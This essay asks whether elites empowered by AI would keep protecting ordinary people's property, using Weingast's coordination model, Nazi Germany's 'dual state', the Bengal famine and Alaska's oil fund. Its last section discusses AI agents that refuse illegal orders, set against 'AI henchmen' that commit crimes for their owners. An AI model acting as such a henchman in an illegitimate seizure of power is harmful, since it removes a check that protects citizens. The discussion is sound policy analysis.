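Some elites might support protecting everyone's property because they or their descendants could need that protection if a company fails or grandchildren waste the family fortune. Suppose a rich man owns 1,000 and would gain 50 from confiscating the majority's property. He should oppose the confiscation if it raises his own chance of losing everything by more than 5 percentage points. If the majority owned so little that his share would be only 1, he should oppose it if the increase is more than 0.1 percentage points. Elites therefore gain least from robbing the people who own least, but property rights also benefit those people least.

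But a human elite can protect its weaker members without protecting everyone. Poor Venetian nobles kept their seats on the Great Council because membership was hereditary. A rich man who worried that his grandchildren might become poor could demand the same protection for them.

Elites may also see little connection between an outsider's rights and their own. Lords had reason to fear a precedent because they all held the same right. The winners of Georgia's land lottery had a different status from the Cherokee, so they did not have to fear the same treatment. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee was still a mistake, because other Indian nations became less willing to negotiate with the United States. Even if he is right, the removal damaged relations with other outsiders and left white Americans' property secure.

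Patel's comparison has a similar weakness. American workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and because pensioners vote. Members of an elite would not normally expect to join the majority, and they might be able to change the tax law instead of breaking it. A commenter on Patel's post noted that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy as an example.

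### How a ruler divides people

Insiders may also profit when a ruler attacks somebody else. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the defence of rights as a coordination problem between two groups of citizens. The ruler loses power if both groups resist him. He can attack one group's rights as long as the other supports him, and he may buy that support with part of what he takes.

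Suppose groups A and B each have 8. The ruler tries to take 6 from A and offers B 2 of it for not resisting. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

| | B resists | B goes along |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 1, B has 10 |
| **A goes along** | A has 2, B has 7 | A has 2, B has 10 |

B does better by going along, whatever A does. A can see this, so it does not resist either, and the ruler succeeds.

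B might act differently if it expected to need A's help later. Resisting now gives B 7 instead of 10, a loss of 3. If the ruler later attacked B in the same way, B would have 7 with A's help and 2 without it, a difference of 5. If B cares about the future as much as the present, it should defend A when it thinks the chance of being next is above 60 percent. Without the bribe, resisting would lose B only 1, and a chance above 20 percent would be enough.

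B's fear of being next can therefore restrain a ruler, but only if A's help is worth having. If the ruler's machines could defeat A whether or not B joined in, B would gain nothing by earning A's loyalty. Members of an elite would have little reason to defend a majority whose help made no difference, even if they had reason to defend each other.

Weingast applied his theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II drove his Whig opponents out of many town governments with the Tories' help. His brother James II then used similar methods against the Tories, who joined the Whigs in replacing him. Parliament's Declaration of Rights listed what kings could no longer do, which made it easier for both parties to recognise future violations.

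The Tories had learned that they could be the next targets, but neither they nor the Whigs concluded that they had to protect Catholics. A law of 1700 barred Catholics from buying or inheriting land unless they swore oaths that their faith forbade. Many families evaded it with the help of Protestant trustees. The law's treatment of Catholics did not make Protestant landowners less secure.

Even a dictator may want law among his supporters. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader who can cheat his past supporters will find it hard to recruit new ones. He can do better by setting up a court in which supporters judge how he treats them. This court need not hear complaints from anyone else. If AI let him rule with fewer supporters, the court could bind him just as firmly while protecting fewer people.

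Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that ordinary people will help to enforce law only if it is clear, stable and open to everyone. This is a reason to make law more general, similar to Gowder's, but automated police would remove it by making ordinary people's help unnecessary.

### Ordinary law in Nazi Germany

The lawyer Ernst Fraenkel saw Nazi Germany uphold the law for insiders while it terrorized outsiders. He was Jewish and had defended trade unionists and opponents of the Nazis in Berlin before he fled in 1938. *The Dual State* (1941) described Nazi Germany as two states in one. In the "normative state", courts still applied statutes, enforced contracts and protected property, because a capitalist economy needed predictable rules. In the "prerogative state", the party and the secret police could do what they liked to anyone they considered an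 enemy, and no court could stop them.

Assadi thinks weaker people are safer when they already belong to the same property system as stronger ones. German Jews did belong to the same system, and owned homes and businesses under the same civil code as their neighbours. In January 1933 they owned about 100,000 businesses. By 1938 about two-thirds of these had closed or passed to non-Jews, often at very low prices. Like group B when it accepts its bribe, many other Germans saw a chance to gain, by buying cheaply or getting rid of a competitor, when they could have seen a threat to their own property.

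The people whom ordinary law protected were less safe than they seemed. Fraenkel pointed out that the prerogative state could decide which cases belonged to it, so the courts heard only the cases it left to them. In 1933 the government threatened the aircraft manufacturer Hugo Junkers with a treason charge and made him hand over his patents and control of his companies. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen had given the Nazis money, but they confiscated his fortune after he opposed the war and fled in 1939.

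Political insiders were in even more danger. In the summer of 1934, Hitler had the leaders of his own paramilitary force murdered, along with a former chancellor. Within days, his government issued a law declaring the killings legal.

Still, most businessmen who stayed out of politics kept their property. The economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner argued in 2006 that industrial firms generally remained free to choose what to produce and could even refuse government contracts. A factory owner who was not Jewish and kept quiet could reasonably have thought he was unlikely to lose his property.

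Assadi mentions Martin Niemöller, the pastor whose famous lines about failing to speak out inspired part of his argument. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. People may recognise the danger to themselves only after the first victims have lost everything. Foreign armies ended the dual state after twelve years, so we cannot tell how long its insiders would have put up with it.

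### What property law leaves out

Even an elite that respected everyone's property might not protect people who owned very little. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours he doubts that anyone would in practice respect even the rights of humans who owned a vast machine economy but did not run it, work in it or understand it. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they could not keep collecting a small rent forever.

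His examples show more convincingly how people could lose their wealth legally. English aristocrats owned most of the land and had the best political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, but much of the new wealth went to other people. Later, cheap American grain reduced their rents, and Parliament raised the top rate of tax on inherited estates to 40 percent by 1919. Many sold their land even though no one had violated their property rights.

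Duvenaud also mentions property taxes, which can force old people to leave houses that have become too expensive for them. Something similar could happen to people living on investments. Suppose a family owns a home, has shares worth 1,000 that pay 40 a year, and needs 30 a year to live. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, the family's yearly costs, including property tax, might rise to 50. It would then have to sell some shares each year, which would reduce its income the next year. Even if its costs never rose again, the shares would be gone in about 41 years. Today, someone in the family could look for work. Duvenaud points out that people who can no longer sell their labour may have no way to recover once they lose their capital.

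The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 percent of the country's household wealth, so if they lost their wages, secure property rights would mostly protect other people's property from them.

Perhaps 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, even though courts and police in that part of British India still protected property. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the food supply was only slightly smaller than usual, but wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. Farm labourers starved because they could no longer buy food, although nobody had taken anything from them. Some historians think Sen underestimated the crop failure. Even so, people with land or savings were much more likely to survive.

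An AI-empowered elite could let something similar happen without breaking the rules its members keep among themselves. Duvenaud expects early AI to make most goods and services cheaper, so people might live well for a long time. He thinks competition with machines for land and energy would become dangerous only later. People might then see a family that used an acre of land for its own comfort as "criminally decadent".

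### Spreading ownership

If everyone owned part of the AI economy, they could share its profits without working. Broad ownership could also make people's fear of being robbed next a stronger protection for those poorer than them. If wealth rose in small steps from the poorest people to the richest, robbing those at the bottom would alarm the people just above them. A wide gap between owners and everyone else gives an elite an obvious way to separate the people it protects from the people it robs.

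In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax, in shares, of 2.5 percent of their market value. The shares, along with money from a tax on private land, would go into a fund that paid every adult citizen.

Giving people shares does not ensure they keep them. In 1992 the Russian government began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money or distrusted the scheme sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few businessmen soon controlled much of Russian industry. A government can prevent this by holding the shares in a common fund, but then people depend on the government to pay them.

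Alaska has such a fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor faced a budget deficit and cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later upheld his decision. The state could therefore reduce Alaskans' income from the fund without expropriating them. But they could vote, and the governor lost much of his popularity and did not win a second term.

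### Rights that are hard to repeal

Alaska could have protected the dividend by writing it into the constitution too. Some constitutions go further and make certain rights impossible to amend. West Germany did this in 1949 for human dignity and a few basic principles of government, after the Nazis had used the previous constitution's procedures to destroy it. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by the required two-thirds majority to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The government had arrested many of the Communist members beforehand, and storm troopers surrounded the building during the vote.

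Entrenched rights, like court rulings, can show people when to resist a ruler together, but they do not give people the power to do so. For example, the US Constitution's promise of equal protection did not stop southern states from taking the vote away from black citizens. Entrenchment would therefore help most if the police, soldiers or machines that enforced the law also obeyed it.

### AI that refuses orders

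Dragu and Polborn argue that rulers keep to the law partly because they depend on administrators to carry out their policies. An administrator is more willing to refuse an illegal order if he expects his colleagues to refuse too. Well-known laws make joint refusal easier, since everyone can recognise the same order as illegal. Replacing administrators with obedient AI would remove this restraint, just as replacing soldiers would.

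In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their owners but willing to commit crimes for them. They are especially concerned about AI agents that work for governments. If a president ordered such agents to close parliament illegally, all of them might refuse at once, without having to guess what the others would do.

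However, a ruler may make his orders legal. The prerogative state in Germany rested on an emergency decree of 28 February 1933, which suspended civil liberties after a fire at the parliament building. President Hindenburg issued it under his constitutional powers. A law-following AI might have refused to murder prisoners, but it could have accepted the decree as valid grounds for imprisoning them without trial.

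Anthropic asks its AI models to consider more than legality. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares this refusal to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether they remain accountable to courts and elections, and whether they are acting openly. By those criteria, a model might have objected to the 1933 decree, which had no end date and left prisoners unable to challenge their detention.

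This gives the model more discretion and the company that trains it more influence. Anthropic can rewrite the document, and says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A government that wanted a more obedient system could order one from another company or build its own. Training may also fail to produce the intended behaviour, and nobody has seen how these models would act during a real attempt to seize power.

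Both approaches are better suited to stopping a coup than to preventing neglect. An AI system that refused to help overthrow an elected government could still process an eviction correctly, or calculate a benefit payment that parliament had lawfully cut to almost nothing.
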